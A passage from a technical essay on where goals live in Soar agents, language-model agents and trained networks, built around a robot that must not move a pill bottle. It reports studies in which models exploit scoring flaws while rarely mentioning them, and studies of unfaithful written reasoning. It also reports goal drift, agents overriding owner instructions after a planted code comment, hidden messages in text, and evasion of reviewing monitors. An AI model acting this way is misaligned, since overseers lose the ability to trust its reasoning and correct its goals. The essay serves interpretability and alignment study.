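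The criticism about method applies less directly to inspection, since an inspector isn't trying to confirm a theory of the mind, but the complaint about irrelevant specification applies almost entirely. A program can't run until somebody has settled every detail, including many that the theory doesn't cover, so a reader of the program can't tell which details are part of the theory. An inspector faces the opposite risk, because a detail that a psychologist would dismiss as mere implementation may still affect how the arm moves.

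In *A systematic methodology for cognitive modelling* (1996), Cooper, Fox and colleagues proposed a way to separate an architecture's essential assumptions from its implementation details. They wrote an executable version of Soar in Sceptic and altered its working memory in three experiments. Rosenbloom lists this work with the Z specification among the attempts to put a cognitive architecture into logical or mathematical terms. Unlike the Z specification, the Sceptic version can be run, so a researcher can change one assumption and see whether the behaviour changes. An assumption belongs in the description of the architecture if changing it alters the behaviour, and is probably an implementation detail if the behaviour stays the same across a good range of tasks.

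The six-rule robot illustrates both outcomes. If a new version of Soar stored the entries in working memory in a different order, the robot would still take the plate and the cup and then wait, because all matching rules fire before the choice and none of the robot's choices depends on the order of the entries. Now suppose the new version deletes each entry 20 cycles after it was written, unless the sensors renew it. If the owner gives the warning about medicine five cycles before the order to clear the table, the warning disappears first, and for five cycles the robot has the task without the restriction. If it chooses its second object during those cycles, it takes the pills. If the owner had given both instructions at once, they would have disappeared together and the robot would have stopped clearing.

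The rules are the same in all these runs, so the objection that they alone determine the robot's behaviour is too strong, even for a robot this small.

### Symbols named GOAL

Readable rules have a danger of their own, because readers tend to believe the names in them. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper about mistakes that AI researchers make. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, one of the three mistakes it concentrates on is "wishful mnemonics". Programmers make this mistake when they give part of a program a name such as UNDERSTAND or KNOW without evidence that the part does what the word means. Envisioning's glossary entry on the term includes GOAL among its examples.

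Two small rule sets show how little the name settles. Both include R4, R5 and R6 from the earlier robot, which favour nearer objects, send commands to the arm and propose waiting as a last resort. They differ in the rest:

```
Set A
  goal    leave objects labelled "pills"

  A1  IF an object is still out
      THEN propose moving that object

  A2  IF a proposed operator would move an object
         with the label that the goal names
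      THEN prohibit that operator

Set B
  B1  IF an object is still out
         and its label does not read "pills"
      THEN propose moving that object
```

With either set, the robot takes the plate, then the cup, and then waits. The two robots also fail in the same ways. For example, if the label is out of view, both take the bottle after the plate. A viewer could not tell the robots apart from a film of any length.

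| Test | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The goal entry. If the inspector changes "pills" to "salt", the robot takes the bottle | The second condition of B1. The same change there has the same effect |
| Route | The trace shows A2 matching the goal entry and prohibiting the move | B1 does not fire for the bottle, so the trace shows nothing about it |
| Exclusivity | Without the entry, the robot takes the bottle, so nothing else was protecting it | Without the condition, the robot takes the bottle, so nothing else was protecting it |

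Set A passes all three tests. Set B has no goal symbol, but the inspector can still find the restriction, edit it and show that the robot's restraint depends on it. The route from the restriction to the behaviour is harder to see, because Set B restrains the robot by never proposing the move, and a trace doesn't record rules that did not fire. The inspector has to read B1, or delete the condition and watch the proposal appear. Whether the condition is a goal or only a restriction is partly a matter of definition, but both versions protect the owner of the medicine equally.

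The two sets can behave differently once someone adds the same rule to both. Suppose the builder gives both robots a rule that proposes and requires moving anything standing in a puddle, and a drink spills around the pill bottle. In set A, the prohibition conflicts with the new requirement, and Soar reaches an impasse. In set B, nothing opposes the new proposal, so the robot picks up the bottle. Reading the original robots' rules would have revealed this difference, but testing the robots would not.

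One more change to set B illustrates McDermott's mistake. The builder adds an entry, "goal: protect the medicine", and a rule that prints "Leaving the medicine alone" whenever the entry is present and the bottle is on the table. The new rule creates no preference, so the entry fails the route test, and deleting it would change only the message. An inspector who searched the trace for the word "goal" would credit the robot with this goal and might never look at the condition in B1 that protects the pills.

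### Replies on behalf of the architecture

Cooper later took a more hopeful view of architectures in general. Critics had argued that the search for the human cognitive architecture was flawed because no experiment could directly refute the resulting theories. In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007), Cooper replies with ideas from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged science by research programmes that develop over time. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters do not give up, and auxiliary hypotheses, which they revise when predictions fail. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) compares this division with the one between a fixed architecture and the content that varies.

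Newell had already appealed to Lakatos, but Cooper finds that Soar followed Lakatos's principles only loosely. He argues that an architecture can still develop scientifically if researchers adopt those principles more carefully. They would state which assumptions they will protect and how they plan to extend the rest, and others could judge the programme by what this guidance produces.

This is a reasonable defence of a research field, but it gives a robot's owner little to rely on, because a research programme can progress for decades while a particular agent knocks over the pills. It also draws attention to how much Soar has changed. R3, for example, would not work in the 1987 version. A guarantee about "Soar" therefore applies to only one version, and the inspector should record the version number along with the rules.

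Another reply is that different architectures agree. Laird explains that similarities among Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer architecture, led to the Common Model of Cognition. First published in 2017, the model is an abstract specification of what an architecture for human-like cognition should contain. Researchers have also compared it with brain-imaging data. Rosenbloom, who helped develop the model, reports that Stocco and colleagues (2021) used it to predict how functional circuits in the human brain connect. Its predictions were more accurate than those of standard neuroscience models, although it had no task knowledge and nobody had implemented it as a program.

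That is good evidence that an architecture without content can still predict something. But it predicted the pattern of connections in human brains, not anybody's choices. Knowing that the robot's architecture fits the Common Model would not help an inspector work out whether the robot will take the cup or the bottle.

The Common Model doesn't fix the line between architecture and knowledge, either. Sigma has a graphical architecture underneath a cognitive one. According to *Thoughts on Architecture*, some Common Model capabilities, such as a particular kind of memory for facts, belong to a third layer that partly consists of skills and knowledge. So a feature that one architecture guarantees may depend in another on content that somebody can edit. The model is also still changing. The Soar project's publication list includes a 2025 proposal by Laird, Rosenbloom and others to extend it with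 metacognition, or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

The most helpful reply for an inspector is to accept much of the objection that the architecture underdetermines behaviour. An audit concerns a particular agent, including its rules and facts, so whether the inspector can read those matters more than whether the architecture alone determines behaviour. Rosenbloom's comparison of neural networks and cognitive architectures supports this. He thinks researchers can state the fixed part of a neural network more neatly than that of many cognitive architectures, because a fairly small number of equations covers it. For whole systems, he favours symbolic ones, because rules are a better basis for finding general principles than masses of learned numbers, though he adds that symbols don't guarantee this. If he is right, an agent could have a very simple fixed part and still be opaque.

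Bingham, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues go further in their chapter of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that cognitive architectures consist of distinct modules with clear interfaces, so people can inspect and verify each one independently. This is plausible for the architecture's own parts, such as the procedure that interprets preferences, but less so for the rules that the procedure works on. R3 and the decision procedure are each correct when read alone, yet the robot still takes the pills when the label isn't available to R1. The fault is in how the parts depend on one another. Bingham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts have built most existing architectures painstakingly by hand, to explain a small set of phenomena in narrow tasks. That narrowness may partly explain the clean interfaces.

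For the current version of Soar, the division is roughly as follows. The entries in the middle column are true of every agent, as long as the program implements the architecture correctly.

| Matter | What the architecture guarantees | What depends on the rules and other content |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an operator | The same procedure interprets all preferences | Which operators and preferences exist |
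| Prohibitions | Soar does not select an operator while a prohibition against it stands in the same state | Whether a rule creates the prohibition, recognises the object and covers substates too |
| Task goals | Nothing. Soar has no standard place for them | Whether the agent represents a goal, where, and what tests it |
| Names | Only a few names have built-in meanings | Whether an entry called "goal" does anything |
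| Impasses | Soar creates a substate and records the reason, which rules can't alter | How the agent resolves the impasse, if it does |
| Commands to the motors | Substates have no motor connection of their own | Whether any rule checks commands on the output link, and whether outside functions bypass it |
| Chunking, when on | Soar builds new rules from its record of the reasoning in substates | What that reasoning tested, and so when the new rule applies |
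| Reward learning, when on | A fixed formula updates the numeric preferences | What earns a reward |
| Safety of the medicine | Nothing | Everything above, plus what the camera can see |

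## Where language-model agents keep their goals

No table of guarantees like Soar's could cover every language-model agent, because each team writes its own scaffold, and the language model, the only component all the agents share, contains no rules that anyone can read. An inspector has to examine each agent separately and work out what each component contributes.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose the builder takes Soar out of the household robot and installs a language model. The scaffold runs a loop like this one:

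```
repeat
  1  join the system prompt, task text, plan, saved notes and
     a description of the camera image into one prompt
  2  send the prompt to the model and receive text
  3  split the text into reasoning, a revised plan and an action
  4  if the permissions forbid the action, report an error
  5  otherwise send the action to the arm
  6  save a note of what happened
```

The builder writes the system prompt, which comes before everything else, and the owner supplies the task text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next. Whatever affects the next action must therefore be in the weights, in the text the scaffold sends, or in the scaffold's code.

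| Part | Example in the robot | What it holds | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You control a household robot" | Goals and knowledge | The builder, and others if the builder allows | The builder |
| Task text | "Clear the table but never move the medicine" | Mostly goals | Owner and builder | The owner |
| Plan | "Plate, then cup, then stop" | Subgoals | Anyone with the log | The model, at every step |
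| Memory store | "The orange bottle holds pills" | Mostly knowledge, sometimes old instructions | Anyone with access to the store | The model, the builder, and anyone whose words the agent saves |
| Tool permissions | The arm may move objects or wait | Restrictions, which can enforce a goal | The builder | The builder |
| Control loop | The six steps above | Procedures, and implicit goals such as when to stop | The builder | The builder, or the agent if it can edit its own code |
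| Model weights | Billions of numbers | Both, in no readable form | Anyone with the file, but only as numbers | Whoever can train the model further |

The scaffold stores this agent's goals and facts in the same format, as plain text. One saved note might read "the orange bottle holds pills" and another "leave the orange bottle alone". An inspector of a Soar agent can at least search for the rules that test a memory entry, but this agent has no such rules to search for, because only the model interprets its notes.

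One instruction can also exist in several copies. According to *My research agenda and work* (Herd, 2026), coding agents keep lists of plans and subgoals, and their scaffolds insert the current goals into the prompt at intervals. Repetition helps as long as the copies agree. If the model rewrites the task as "plate, bottle, cup", every later call receives the owner's sentence together with a plan that contradicts it. The scaffold may also shorten a long history to "the owner wants a clear table", which leaves the prohibition in the log but not in the prompt. For the location test, the inspector should read the prompt that the scaffold sent before the movement, because the stored conversation may contain more.

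The log records only the model's input and output, though an output such as "I'll start with the plate and leave the pill bottle where it is" looks more informative than a Soar trace. The model produces that output through a long series of arithmetic operations, none of which carries a label such as "checked the instruction about medicine".

The inspector can still test whether the sentence matters by editing it. If the inspector replaces "medicine" with "cup" and the robot starts to protect the cup and take the bottle, the sentence clearly affects its behavior. Deleting the sentence may reveal less than deleting the never-move entry did in the six-rule robot, because a language model has learned from a lot of text about medicines and might leave the pills alone without being asked. It might also move them out of a child's reach, which the owner has forbidden.

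The inspector has to repeat each rerun, because the scaffold usually samples the model's output at random. If the robot leaves the bottle alone in 300 independent runs of the same situation, the inspector can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Model checking the six rules covered every run of the model, but these 300 runs cover only one arrangement of the table and one wording of the prompt.

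The builder can get some of that certainty back by moving the prohibition into the permissions, so that step 4 refuses any command to move an object whose label reads "pills". This check is ordinary code that an inspector can read, and it blocks the command whatever the model has written. Like R3, it fails if the label faces away from the camera. It also doesn't stop the robot from moving the cup that leans on the bottle, because moving a cup is permitted, so the robot still depends on the model to avoid that.

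### How the 2023 framework maps these parts onto Soar

Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework that describes language agents in terms taken from cognitive architectures, with Soar as the main example. They start from a similarity between language models and rules. A rule that extends a text $X$ with a continuation $Y$ can be written $X \rightarrow XY$. A language model allows many continuations and assigns each a probability, $P(Y \mid X)$, so they call it a probabilistic production system.

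In the robot, $X$ is the whole prompt and $Y$ might be "move plate". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "move plate", 0.09 to "move cup" and 0.01 to "move bottle". R3 depended on a few conditions that an inspector could read one at a time. Here the condition is the entire prompt, and the probabilities don't show which sentence in it made "move bottle" less likely. Sumers and colleagues call this opaqueness the main disadvantage of language models compared with traditional rules. The advantage of a language model is that nobody has to write the rules.

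| Soar | Counterpart in the framework | Consequence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Variables that persist between model calls, including active goals | Readable, but mostly as free text |
| Rules | The model's weights (implicit) and the agent's code (explicit) | Only the code is readable |
| Long-term facts and episodes | Stores of text or past events | Readable if the builder keeps them |
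| Proposing, comparing and selecting operators | A planning stage that proposes, evaluates and selects actions | Some agents leave out stages |
| Applying an operator | An execution stage | The log shows the command |
| Chunking and reward learning | Saving new notes, code or prompts, or training the weights | Saved text and code stay readable, while retrained weights do not |

The planning row matters most for the route test. Sumers and colleagues classify several agents by their planning stages. ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with actions, only proposes actions. Tree of Thoughts proposes several options, evaluates them and selects one. A robot built like ReAct would move the plate and leave no record that it had considered moving the bottle. If the robot evaluated its options separately, its log might contain a low score for moving the bottle, which is at least comparable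 to a preference.

Their summary of Soar makes the analogy look closer than it is. They write that Soar applies the rule that "matches best", but Soar combines the preferences of many rules, which lets an inspector see R3's contribution separately from R4's. A single model call merges all such contributions into one set of probabilities.

The framework also draws the line between architecture and knowledge differently from Soar. Soar's decision procedure is fixed, whereas Sumers and colleagues count the decision procedure as part of the agent's code, and therefore as a kind of memory that the agent could in theory rewrite. In 2023 they knew of no agent that did so, and they warned that writing to this memory could introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. "Cognitive architecture" in their title thus means a way of organising an agent, which can differ between agents.

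Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that CoALA leaves open how to build such agents. They suggest borrowing designs from cognitive models, and define a template as a graph with no loops, in which each node is a model or a tool and each arrow passes text forward. One planner they describe has six modules, including one that proposes actions and one that monitors for errors. They argue that such templates make agents easier to interpret. This is plausible for the arrows, because an inspector could see whether the error monitor had received the instruction about medicine. The claim is weaker for a node that contains a language model, which is still a function from text to probabilities over text.

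### What language agents have not copied from Soar

Soar's impasses appear only in a footnote to the 2023 framework, but they are one of the main subjects of a later review, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. In it, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with eight families of general agent software and 42 systems built around particular mechanisms, as these stood on 26 July 2026. They avoided labels such as "memory" and "planning" because two systems can share a label and work quite differently. For each mechanism, they asked what state it reads, what triggers it, what it changes, and whether the outcome affects later behaviour.

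Every match received two codes. The E code records how the modern mechanism relates to the old one, and the D code records how much of the mechanism actually operates.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | The modern source names the older architecture as the origin of the mechanism |
| E2 | The implemented state and control structure correspond |
| E3 | A different internal organisation solves the same control problem |
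| E4 | The structures look alike, with no evidence that one came from the other |
| D0 | Only the idea or label is similar |
| D1 | The software offers an operation with a similar role |
| D2 | The relevant state and components exist explicitly |
| D3 | A trigger carries out the control action automatically |
| D4 | Experience changes how the mechanism operates later |

A scaffold that lets the robot's model save the note "unsure about the bottle" might reach D2. To reach D3, it would also need code that stops the arm whenever such a note appears, and to reach D4, earlier mistakes would have to change when the arm stops. Fan and Lan think the step from D2 to D3 is often a matter of authority, because at D2 the information is there but nothing has to act on it. They add that agents often store plans and reflections as ordinary language whose meaning depends on a later model call, so even a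 clearly labelled field doesn't guarantee any behaviour. Passing the location test may therefore only establish D2.

For Soar, they found partial matches in separate systems:

| Soar mechanism | Modern systems | What they do | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impasse and substate | PALADIN, AgentDebugX | Diagnose an error and choose a recovery to suit it | E3/D3 |
| Protected workspace | Shepherd | Returns to an earlier point and tries a changed branch without destroying the original record | E2/D3 |
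| Chunking | AgentHER, Reflexion | Use failed attempts to change later behaviour | E3/D4 |

No system in the review had all four parts of what Fan and Lan call a bundle: the agent identifies the type of impasse, works on it in an isolated substate, returns a defined result, and compiles the resolution into a rule with the conditions that made it valid. With this bundle, the robot would respond to a tie between plate and cup by opening a workspace where it could try movements without moving the arm. Existing agents are more likely to write "either would do" and continue. A model's remark about its uncertainty is ordinary generated text, without the protection that Soar gives its record of an impasse.

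But the standard is a somewhat idealised Soar, as the push rule learned from the salt cellar showed. A language-model agent with the full bundle would need the same checks as a Soar agent.

Fan and Lan say their codes are provisional. One person assigned them, and the planned second coding had not happened. They didn't record how many results their searches returned, so nobody can estimate what they missed, and each code describes the most advanced example they found, not the typical agent. Finding a single system can also remove a gap from their list, which had six missing bundles until they found that a system called GraSP already implemented one. They don't claim that adding Soar's bundle would make agents more reliable, but propose experiments to test whether it would.

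### Herd's case for goals in English

The scaffold's readable parts might matter more than the missing impasses. Seth Herd, who worked on neural network models of the brain for 23 years before turning to AI alignment, wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) soon after the first popular language-model agents appeared. He pointed out that these agents take their goals in English and reason about them much as people do, so important parts of alignment might be easier than most researchers had thought. Because the agents "think in English", he wrote, they offer "incredibly easy interpretability".

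Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, similarly argue that language agents store their goals in a form people can read and that their architecture makes their behaviour predictable. This resembles Newell's knowledge level, except that an observer can read the agent's goals and beliefs in a file rather than having to infer them from behaviour. The file helps predict the agent's behaviour only if the model acts on what the file contains.

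Herd listed several exceptions at the time. The agent could misinterpret its starting goals or lose them among its own subgoals. If it kept learning, its behaviour would shift. Training might also produce a model with goals of its own that wouldn't appear in the English text.

Replies to Herd's posts that spring were mostly friendly, but some readers were less optimistic about the approach. One said that people could read and edit the scaffold, but that the model inside it remained almost a black box. The same reader warned that even the readable part could be hard to check, because a model might hide information in innocent-looking text and the transcripts might be too long and complex for anyone to follow. Another asked how anyone would keep control of such agents once they began to improve themselves.

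Herd has since become more cautious about the predictions and less so about the general idea. In a later comment on the 2023 post, he wrote that he was unsure whether agents had changed the alignment landscape. Step-by-step reasoning had worked less well than he expected until developers trained models specifically for it. He had also come to think the biggest advantage of these agents is that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended. That advantage lies in the weights, which an inspector can't read.

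By 2026, Herd described his early work on scaffolds as "largely wrong about speed and ordering". He still expects prompts to help developers align advanced agents, though he admits this sounds "laughably weak". He treats alignment as a property of the whole system, of which the model is one important part. He favours adding a separate copy of the model to review each action before the agent carries it out, though a sufficiently intelligent main model could probably evade this review. On his profile page, Herd writes that people can probably align such agents until they are about as competent and autonomous as a human, after which "it gets really dicey".

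Herd's argument holds only if a goal written in the prompt keeps governing what the agent does and the agent's written reasoning reflects what produced its actions. Experiments can test both conditions.

### Goals that stay in the prompt and lose their effect

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep following a written goal over a long task. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt gave it one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation made the two goals incompatible. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to change. A typical email explained how much a pension fund needed better returns.

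The main score measures how much less of its available budget an agent invests in stocks that fit its goal than it does in a baseline run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran four models with 20 random seeds for each setting. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything else, reduced the drift in every case.

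The forceful prompt wasn't enough when the task required the agent to switch goals. In a second experiment, the agent pursued profit for a time as a step towards reducing emissions, then had to notice that this phase was over and return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. All the models were worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

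The system prompt stayed in place throughout, so the goal would have passed the location test at every step, but the text around it changed. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They conclude that the agents increasingly copied the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

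Newer models did much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any they tried, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then let each model take over after GPT-4o mini had run the fund for 30 steps and drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned reliably to the goal in the system prompt. Versions trained to reason before answering resisted the inherited drift better, although two of them typically identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

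Another experiment by Menon and colleagues is almost the same as the inspector's edit. They gave each agent the goal of maximising profit, changed the system prompt after 15 steps to minimising emissions, and watched the next ten steps. They counted a run as a success if the average drift away from the old goal exceeded 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard version of Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so an inspector who read their edited prompts would have been wrong about what they were pursuing. In the six-rule Soar robot, the same kind of edit took effect at once.

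Two written goals can also conflict. When the system prompt set a goal of profit and the next message set a goal of lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. The Gemini models and the standard Claude model mostly followed the later message. All the models received the same text, so the priority between the two goals must have come from the weights. A model's behaviour in this test did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more than any model except the two GPT models, yet it was among the most likely to drift when given another agent's history.

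*Inherited Goal Drift* also includes a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first. With five seeds per experiment, most models recovered from a drifted history better there than in the trading task. The results show that an unchanged sentence in the prompt can lose its influence. They don't give a drift rate for current agents, because the effect depends on the setting and developers have since replaced all these models.

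Some of the competing goals come from training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests on three models and three pairs of values. The agents readily broke instructions that went against strongly held values such as security and privacy, and resisted drifting away from those values. Comments in the code were enough to make agents break instructions, so somebody with permission to edit the code could do this by describing a made-up security problem in a comment. For the robot, the equivalent might be a note on the table that reads "These pills are dangerous, please put them away." The owner's instruction would still be in the prompt, but a learned concern for safety might override it.

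### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent, at the end of its run, what goal it was following. The answers matched the behaviour fairly well. Models that had drifted further were more likely to name the wrong goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This is encouraging for Herd's argument, but an agent can answer accurately by reading its own record of trades, as an outside observer would, so an accurate answer doesn't show that the named goal produced the trades.

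*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the link more directly. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring made a high score easy to get. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

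Written reasoning can still be useful despite these figures. A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, because the hint takes no working out. But if a model needs written steps to complete a long plan, the text is part of the process that produces the answer, so a monitor has a better chance of catching a dangerous plan.

How long this advantage lasts depends on how much models can work out without writing down their reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

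Choosing between a plate and a bottle of pills is easy enough that the robot's model could do it without writing anything about medicine, or could cite the owner's instruction when it had actually chosen by distance. The method of the hint experiment therefore suits this case better than reading the explanation. The inspector can run pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction, or only in how far away the bottle is, and count how often the choice changes. That would show which of the two affects the choice in the situations tested, but the inspector would have to look inside the network to learn how the model represents either one.

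## Finding goals inside trained neural networks

A neural network consists of its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes from the weights for each new input. None of these numbers is designated to store a goal. For a learned policy, the closest thing to a written goal is the reward function, which is part of the training program. It determines how training changes the weights, but the finished robot never computes it, so it is only evidence about how the robot learned. A Soar agent that learns from reward, by contrast, still contains its reward rule.

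Suppose the builder penalises the household robot in training whenever the pill bottle moves, but the bottle always stands at the back of the table. A policy that avoids medicine and a policy that avoids the back of the table would earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to learn. The robot would clear the table skilfully under either policy, so the builder couldn't tell from its skill which one it had learned.

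### Competence without the intended goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified.

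An observer could describe the learned goal as "move right" or as "go to the wall". To test which description fits, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "move right".

The training method used here gives a network two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. An inspector looking for where the network stores its goal might start with the critic. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had not learned to track the coin any more than the actor had. But the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall that the actor moved the agent through, so an inspector who relied on them would have inferred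 the wrong goal for the agent's movements.

Varying the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. But the designer has to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its reward had been correct throughout training, but nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

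*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each in over 250 new environments. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes the goals an agent learns. For now, finding out what a network has learned requires examining the network as well as its training.

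### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network trained by Langosco and colleagues. The network has 3.5 million weights and steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

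The choice between them is partly predictable from distances in the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. An ideal route-finder would use only the number of steps. The network seems to have at least two goals, and being close to the cheese in a straight line helps to trigger one of them.

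About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were active wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, they copied the 11 channels' activations from a run on one maze into a run on another. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two runs, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

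The gap between the two figures is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse through the cheese's position. The 11% shows that they carry something else too. The 60% of mazes where nothing changed are harder to interpret, because the new position may have required the same turn, or other parts of the network may still have encoded the cheese's real position.

In a cruder edit, the researchers set one of 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The researchers scored such edits by the probability of each step on the direct route, averaged so that long routes aren't penalised. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. These scores are per-step averages, not success rates, so at 0.647 the mouse would follow a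 ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time.

Putting real cheese on a square drew the mouse there more reliably than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find.

They describe the 11 channels as goal representations, but by the standard applied to the Soar robot the channels are closer to knowledge. They record where the cheese is, much as R1's mark recorded which object was medicine. Editing them changes where the mouse looks for cheese, but not whether it seeks cheese. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to seek the cheese, and often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect,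 but if it represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to seek it.

Their best candidate for such a dial is a similar difference for the top-right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network that plays Sokoban well on an eight-by-eight board had learned to plan, even though its designers gave it no built-in way to simulate moves.

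Bush and colleagues mainly used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could do little of the puzzle-solving itself, and it did far better than a probe given only the board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually link boxes to targets. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps, the arrows became more accurate, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

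To test whether the network acts on this plan, they wrote a different one into it. A probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. Adding that list to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Each test level was designed with a short solution and a long one. Without the edit, the network took the short one. The edit wrote "never" along the short route, at every step, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. It counted as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. The control edits used random vectors of similar size.

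| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network evidently uses the information the probes decode, and does so more dependably for the player's route than for the box's. The random-vector control matters because some random vectors also worked quite often, and their success rates for the player's route had standard deviations of over 30 percentage points. The 200 levels of each type also came from only 25 designs, which were rotated and reflected.

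In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further, analysing a similar network without probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that many can be read directly. For example, a channel might be active on every square from which the network plans to push a box right. They then traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights start path segments next to boxes and targets, others extend the segments a square at a time, and others let the stronger of two competing paths suppress the weaker. When they strengthened the extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

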